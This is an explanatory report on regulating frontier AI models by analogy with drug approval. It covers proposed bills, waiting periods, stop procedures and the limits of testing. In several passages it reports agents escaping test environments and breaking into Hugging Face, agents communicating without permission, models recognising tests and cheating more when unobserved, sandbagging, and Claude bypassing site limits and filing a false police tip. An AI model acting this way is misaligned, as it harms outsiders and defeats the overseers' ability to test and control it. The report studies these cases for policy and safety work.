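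In early June, OpenAI proposed mandatory tests before release. Under the proposal, the tester could not block a model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation. By contrast, a drug company must keep waiting if the FDA misses its target date. The institute also found that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure risks, set thresholds or assess models.

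Eight days later Anthropic published its own framework alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. Amodei wanted developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the four risks that the mandatory tests would cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that automates AI research.

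The bill that Anthropic privately showed to lawmakers in the autumn was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

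Under that draft, the government would have had to show that a model was dangerous, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe. If nobody understood a model well enough to call the risk foreseeable and imminent, the developer could have released it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic said the bill contained the same sensible policies it had publicly supported since June.

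Amodei's next plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), went much further. It rejects a pause in AI development but proposes five principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company and check whether its safety practices work as it describes. The other two principles concern the speed of development and include a wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

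Under Amodei's proposal, the government could follow a defined procedure to block a release, an internal use or a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Including training runs would move the first checkpoint to before the model exists. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and says that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

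In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure could remove contested judgments, because no one can measure the risks well. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, still prefers a fallible government decision to trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

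### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and whether a developer must pass before going ahead. The details in the table come from Hashim and colleagues, with Amodei's plan added for comparison.

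| Proposal | Checkpoint | Who tests | Who decides | Exit condition | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No general approval before release | Independent verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standard | Data protection law |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Independent verifiers | The regulator must approve | The regulator's approval | Drug approval |
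| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block | Meeting the government's safety standards | Drug approval, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Amodei's plan | Training, internal use and release | Agencies or licensed outsiders | The government can block | No unacceptable risk, and a fixed wait before AI research | The FDA's review before a first trial |

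Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for an earlier version, introduced in July. A new under secretary would license the independent verifiers and write three sets of detailed rules within 180 days, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the earlier version with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one, though the two are still talking.

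Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The Act would answer part of Londoño's complaint, because Congress would have authorised the power to refuse a model. Companies would still need to know what standard they had to meet.

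The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Under the draft, evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it, not only before the public could. The government could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or how much the developer puts into them, and could require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let the government ban fully automated AI research.

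None of the three older regimes has quite this kind of limit. The FDA can stop a trial because of the risk to volunteers, but it does not control how quickly the pharmaceutical industry improves its methods. The hard limit on experimentation in *Robust Technology Regulation* is a closer match.

The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other rules would not apply for 18 months. If a typical model lasts 10 to 15 months, as one critic of an FDA for AI estimates, companies will replace today's models before the government can check them under those rules.

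Government evaluators would also need money and staff. A separate bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, according to LawAI. Independent companies would do the regular audits under that bill, so a system that relied on government evaluators might well cost more.

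### Waiting before AI helps to build AI

Amodei's proposed wait concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The wait ends mainly because time has passed, and the developer does not have to prove anything first. This is similar to the FDA's 30-day review of a first trial. The wait's value depends on what evaluators learn in those weeks and on whether the government is ready to use its separate power to block the model. Amodei has also proposed a stricter test, under which the government would block models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

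Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new AI regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* what would count as self-improvement. An engineer might use a coding agent to tidy a training program, or let it run experiments and choose the best result. Lorica considers short delays for safety tests reasonable but is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model may do internal research. Public use might not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

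*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced on 8 December, that avoids part of this problem by listing what remains allowed. For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights, a developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it internally to automate frontier AI research. A second rule would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into frontier AI research. Both rules would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. Lifland and colleagues are not neutral, since they advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

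Forecasters have estimated how much time a waiting period would gain. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two milestones and a separate estimate for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
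|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The total delay can be longer than one wait because each new generation of models brings another wait. But it is less than the sum of the waits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60–90 day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

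Even so, the estimated delays are far shorter than Amodei had hoped for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. A 126-day delay is about a third of a year. Lifland would lengthen the wait, but would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

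### Waits that companies impose on themselves

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to improve later models' abilities. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice for a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly short and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

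The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Lifland's group estimates that this will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. However, the estimate measures only the postponement, and better security could be worth having even without a delay.

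Another of Anthropic's measures ends when a condition is met, not on a set date. Amodei says the company will not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improve, but Anthropic itself sets the standard and decides when it has met it. The embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR, might make such decisions easier for outsiders to trust. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators too.

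In September, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a mistake in the network's settings and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused some of its training while it strengthened the safeguards, Lorica reports. The pause resembles a clinical hold, except that the company imposed it on itself. A company can act faster than a regulator because it sees the problem first, but it can also resume whenever it likes. Companies that want to agree on a common pace must consider antitrust law.

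### Few rules say how to stop or restart

Perez surveyed forty laws, guidelines and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specifies who should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may run again.

Some of these requirements cover equipment but not who may use it. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it does not specify in any detail who may press the button or on what evidence. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

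A staged regime without rules for restarting has a serious gap. A drug company under a clinical hold knows how to get it lifted, whereas Anthropic and the government had to work out the steps for restoring Fable and Mythos as they went.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Two language models from different developers classified the cases under rules Perez had set beforehand. People probably stop AI systems more often than this, because a system that someone switches off before it does harm may never be recorded as an incident.

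When AI spread false information or caused economic harm, failures to stop it were mostly due to a lack of legal authority. When it caused physical harm, or when agents carried out tasks on their own, the failures were mostly due to a lack of technical ability. A law that gives a regulator the power to halt an AI agent may therefore achieve little unless somebody has the technical means to do so.

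In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, a regulator with full power over OpenAI would not have known to use that power.

Perez would require developers and others to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where one is possible. Authorities could also order an emergency stop through the infrastructure that agents run on, and evaluators would have a right to the evidence needed to justify one. Two members of Congress have proposed part of this in the AI Kill Switch Act, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems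 to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

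## Can tests of an AI model show what clinical trials show about a drug?

Tests can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but they give much weaker evidence than clinical trials do that a product is safe in ordinary use. All three bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, so their effect depends on how well tests can reveal danger. A drug trial measures a few effects of one product in one kind of patient. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot narrow the question this way, and the newest models can often detect when they are being tested.

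### What a drug trial has

PROLONG, the trial that led the FDA to withdraw Makena, had most of the features that make a trial useful. The researchers tested one use of the drug in one narrowly defined group of pregnant women and counted specific outcomes, such as early births. They gave some of the women a placebo to find out what would have happened without the drug.

People use a general-purpose model to write software, ask about symptoms, draft contracts and much else, so its developer can test only a sample of the uses. *Certified Safe* suggests dividing the problem, as aviation regulators do. The regulator would list the requirements for releasing a model, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. Writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments are two of the five main challenges the proposal describes.

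Doctors can count preterm births, but deciding whether an AI model's answer is harmful takes some judgment. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another AI model score each answer from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off could have given a different rate of harmful answers.

The AI equivalent of a placebo group is a group of people who do the same task without the model, perhaps using a search engine or an older model. Researchers can run such experiments with volunteers, but many evaluations score only the model. Researchers then learn little from a high score on a chemistry test about how much more harm people could do with the model than without it.

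A trial should also recruit people who resemble the future patients. This is difficult even for drugs, as the dispute over PROLONG's mostly foreign participants showed. AI developers know even less about their future users, who may include criminals looking for weaknesses and companies that connect the model to new tools.

Finally, drug researchers know most of the harms to look for, and Carpenter and Ezell add that these harms are often common enough in trials to detect with ordinary statistics. AI testers have a much shorter history to draw on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

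### The rule of three

Even a well-designed trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms each patient independently with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none is harmed, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one case. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

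If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the trial can exclude only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 2,000 would not appear in 22% of such trials, but it would affect about 500 of every million people who took the drug. If half of the 3,000 had received a placebo, the trial could exclude only rates above 1 in 500.

The table applies the same rule to an AI model that people use a million times a day.

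| Test runs without a harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a million uses a day is a low figure, given that Angell and colleagues write that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion uses a day, 10,000 test runs without a harmful result would be compatible with up to 300,000 harmful results a day.

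A small sample can also make a risk seem to disappear. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a software tool failed at random at set rates. At the three lowest rates, the tool never failed in 90 batches of trials. Because each batch had at most 50 trials, this was roughly the result expected by chance, but on a graph it looked the same as if the effect under study had vanished.

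The calculation is more complicated for AI agents, which can try again after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails all forty times. If any failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts.

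All these calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that an agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, and point out that the test does not check this. The rule of three also requires independent trials, so ten thousand runs of a hundred prompts reveal little about prompts that nobody thought to write. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for the rare wording that works and then share it.

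### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers can learn more from each test prompt by running it many times. A model's answers vary at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request hundreds of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when they took one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they took 10,000.

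Running a model that many times is expensive, so the researchers also tried a statistical shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model to make it less safe, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With only 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But even innocuous changes to the wording of a question could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one question is a poor guide to the risk when people use the model.

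*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the same problem. The paper notes that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times. A single such failure might delete a company's database or make an irreversible payment.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of questions to forecast the worst result in a much larger set. They measure the probability that each question produces a given behaviour, note how fast that probability rises among the ten riskiest questions, and extend the trend.

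To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that the riskiest question in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it once in 1,000 answers. The negative logarithm of the probability, −ln p, falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 questions. The riskiest of those questions would then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, even though no question in the test of 1,000 did so more than about 0.1% of the time.

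Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for help in making dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but not to show that a model meets a strict limit. The method also assumes that later questions will come from the same source as the test questions, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may change their approach.

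*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that a forecast can also miss a separate kind of failure that never appeared in the sample. If 1 use in 100,000 triggers such a failure, a test with 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of missing it, but it will almost certainly occur in a million uses.

OpenAI has a more direct way to make tests resemble use. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the old model's answers, and has the new model answer instead. AlgeriaTech reports that the company replayed 1.3 million conversations and achieved 92% "directional accuracy", compared with 54% for standard benchmarks. The replays also revealed a form of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1 that traditional tests had missed.

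This is probably the closest AI testing has come to a trial on a sample of future patients. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). At a million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would occur almost five times a day. The old conversations also can't include uses that people will attempt only after a more capable model is available.

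### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, which has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested. Developers have to find out whether this changes its behaviour.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese developers' models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to near the American level within a few months.

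These results concern what a model can recognise when asked. They do not establish that it thinks about tests unprompted or acts differently in them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

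Some models do behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

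In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also found signs inside the model linking awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and complains that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate most. Good results are weak evidence if the model is careful only when it suspects a test, but they may be sound if it would have made the same choice anyway.

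Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen, two OpenAI researchers, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. The line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain its strong effect.

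A regulator therefore can't correct for the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from every good result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Similarly, if patients in a drug trial learned who was receiving the placebo, researchers would still have data but would trust it less.

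### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to certifying a model as safe at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that harm depends on who uses a model's output and for what purpose. A phishing email can read like an ordinary business message, because the dangerous part is often the link or attachment that the sender adds. The model receives only a request for a persuasive email. If it refused every request that someone could misuse, it would be almost useless. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for example in email filters.

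Much the same is true of drugs. A dose of morphine that relieves one patient's pain could kill another. The FDA therefore approves a drug only for a stated use and relies on doctors and pharmacists to control who receives it. An authority could still approve AI models, but the argument suggests that it should approve each model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted users.

The main reply is that some dangerous abilities belong to the model itself. If a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack with little help, that ability is in the weights, and anyone who steals them gets it. Testers can look for it without predicting every use of the model. Anthropic offers one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, which fits both views because the basic abilities are the same but the safeguards and customers differ.

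Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds for everyday misuse, where harmful and harmless requests look alike. It is weaker for the few abilities that could cause a disaster, because downstream defenders may have no time to prepare.

Tests can show that a model has such abilities more easily than they can show that it lacks them. One successful attack in a realistic test shows that the model can carry it out, but a hundred failures may show only that the testers used poor prompts or gave the agent too few tools. The model may even have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluations can therefore support a decision to block a model much better than a decision to approve it. This is a problem for any law that, like drug law, makes the developer prove safety.

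### How much benefit is enough?

Regulators accept side effects in a drug for a deadly cancer that they would not accept in a headache pill. They can make that judgment because a trial measures benefit and harm in the same patients. AI Now's experts noticed that debates about AI usually leave out the benefit, and a measured rate of harm is hard to interpret without it.

Suppose tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations about health. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often the chatbot sends someone to a doctor in time, and on what its users would have done without it. A score on a medical exam measures neither of these, but researchers could learn about both by giving some people the chatbot, leaving others with their usual sources of advice, and comparing the two groups' health afterwards.

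That would work for one use. Across all the uses of a general-purpose model, the benefits and harms also fall on different people. A cancer patient who accepts a drug's risks may live longer by taking it. With AI, an office worker could save an hour a day while a stranger loses money to a fraud that the same model helped write. Trial results can't settle how to weigh the worker's benefit against the stranger's loss, so lawmakers would have to decide.

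A regulator could avoid part of the problem by asking whether a new model is more useful and no more dangerous than the one it replaces. This would be fairly easy to test, because both models can do the same tasks. But "no more dangerous" will never be exactly true, and if the regulator tolerated a slight increase each time, the risk could grow substantially over several generations. The regulator would still need a fixed limit for the worst harms.

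### Where AI is easier to test

In other ways, AI models are much easier to test than drugs. Every unmodified copy of a model has the same weights, while every patient is different. Testers can also repeat a test as often as they can afford. For their study of harmful questions, Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers from each model, about a thousand times the number of patients in a large Phase 3 trial.

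AI testers can also build better control groups than drug researchers can. Drug researchers need large random groups because they cannot observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same moment. An AI tester can run the same model on the same task twice and change one line, as peralice did. If a model fails in real use, its developer can replay the conversation, change the model and check whether the failure recurs.

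Researchers can also examine a model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools could use these signals to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. The signals can also reveal what a model's text leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, states that awareness of a test appeared only in the internal signals in 6.5% of turns, while the model expressed it in words in about 1%.

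Researchers can also change these signals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a team trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is easier than finding an unknown habit in a new model, because the team had trained in the behavior itself and knew what it was. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have for leading commercial models.

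Most AI tests put no one at risk. Testers can therefore try to provoke the worst behaviour, whereas a drug researcher may not give volunteers a lethal dose to find the safe limit. The exception is a test of an AI agent with access to real systems, because the agent can do harm during the test.

AI tests are also fast. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would be too short for most clinical trials, but evaluators could run a model millions of times in that period. They would learn most if the developer also gave them recent real conversations to replay and access to the model's internals, because repeating an unrealistic test would make its results more precise without showing how the model behaves in real use.

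## Is public release the right point at which to control AI?

Public release is too late for the first control on the most capable AI models, because they can do serious harm while still inside the company that made them. Release remains the crucial point for open weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Drug law puts its main checkpoint at sale, and the rules on embryo editing put theirs at transfer to the womb. These checkpoints can come that late because the stage before them is fairly safe for outsiders. An unsold drug harms almost nobody, and an edited embryo that researchers discard after a few days never becomes a child.

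### Risks inside the company

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the filters on the developer's own service. The thief can also copy the weights without limit, whereas a stolen crate of pills contains a fixed number of doses. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it had activated stronger security against weight theft "in conjunction with launching Claude Opus 4". The weights would have been just as useful to a thief before the launch, so a rule on theft would have to apply from the start of training.

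Internal deployment exposes the company, and sometimes outsiders, to the model's mistakes. Staff let models edit code, run programs and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A fault in a model that writes so much code could spread into the company's other systems before any customer had used the model.

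Some of that work goes into building the next model. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, which it used internally for weeks before the public heard of it. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, though the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

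Some computer scientists are skeptical, including Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, according to Scientific American. The figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from seeming advanced, and the company accepts that people are still better than AI at choosing what to work on. But a checkpoint at release would miss this effect, whatever its size, because the company would already have used the model for research.

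### Two incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it gives its public versions. Without being told to, the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. They were looking for answers to test tasks, many of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

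The trouble had started during training. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious this was, so they fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. After an alert on 19 July, the company uncovered the rest, isolated the model's weights and delayed some of its training runs. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI separately paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

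The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Amodei nevertheless feared in September that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which is a guess about future abilities. The incident is much better evidence for the narrower point that a checkpoint at release would never have applied to the model most responsible for it.

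Anthropic's own cases were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude. It ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company found that the effects were minimal.

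On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 to the public in 2025, long before this test.

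Drug trials also expose people to unknown dangers, but their rules confine most of the harm to volunteers. Researchers must explain the risks, obtain each person's consent and begin with a few people. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not consented to anything and did not know that a test was under way. The rules that followed the Asilomar conference are a closer model for AI, because they protect people outside the laboratory by requiring stricter containment for riskier experiments.

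Containment matters even more if a law requires additional tests. Anthropic said in July that safety testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of" (Fortune, 2026). This is a good reason to test early, but also to isolate the model during tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer, but they may resemble real use less closely. A regulator that wanted both safety and realism would need convincing copies of real websites, which take work to build.

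### What counts as a new product?

Wherever the checkpoint is, the law must specify when a developer has to pass it again. Unlike a drug, an AI model may get another round of training, new instructions or access to a company's email, and any of these can change what it does.

If every change to the weights created a new product, a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would need permission almost constantly. The rule also would not cover added tools, which can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the weights. The EU treats all the original developer's later work as one model. This is simpler, but post-training can change a model a great deal. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

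Changes by outsiders are even harder to control. The EU gives an outside company a developer's duties once it modifies a model using a third of the computation that trained the original. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can remove a model's safeguards with far less computation than that. Whoever does it may make the model much more dangerous without taking on any of the original developer's duties.

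A more sensible trigger for review would be a change in what the model can do when used with its tools and safeguards. The developer would repeat a fixed set of tests after each change and ask for a new review if the results crossed a stated limit. Most updates would go through quickly. However, the scheme would have the same weaknesses as the tests, and a model that concealed an ability during testing would not trigger a review.

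Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly avoid the problem, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and those supervisors do not approve each loan. Regulation would similarly apply to the developer, and evaluators who are always present would have less need to know exactly when one model becomes another. They would not, however, oversee the thousands of people outside the company who may alter an open model.

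### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA already regulates medical software that changes after it goes on sale. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. In the plan, the company lists the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, the lowest accuracy it will accept, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. It would still have to apply again to make the software look for tumours.

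Such a plan works when the maker can foresee the change and measure its effect on one task. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, whose makers may not be able to do either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices rely on a general model from another company, which may update it at any time. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates. It is also considering which changes makers would only have to document and which would need its permission first.

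The agency would look at how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that risk rises with both. A program that estimates someone's chance of heart disease is therefore less worrying than one that tells a patient whether to go to hospital.

A medical device might have to pass a competence test before sale, inspired by how doctors qualify. It would answer benchmark questions and then work on real cases, perhaps in a "shadow deployment", where it runs alongside normal care without affecting any patient. Testers could do something similar with general AI agents by recording what an agent proposed to do and comparing it with what the staff did. The method is less informative for long tasks, because the agent's early steps are never carried out and testers can't see how it would respond to the results.

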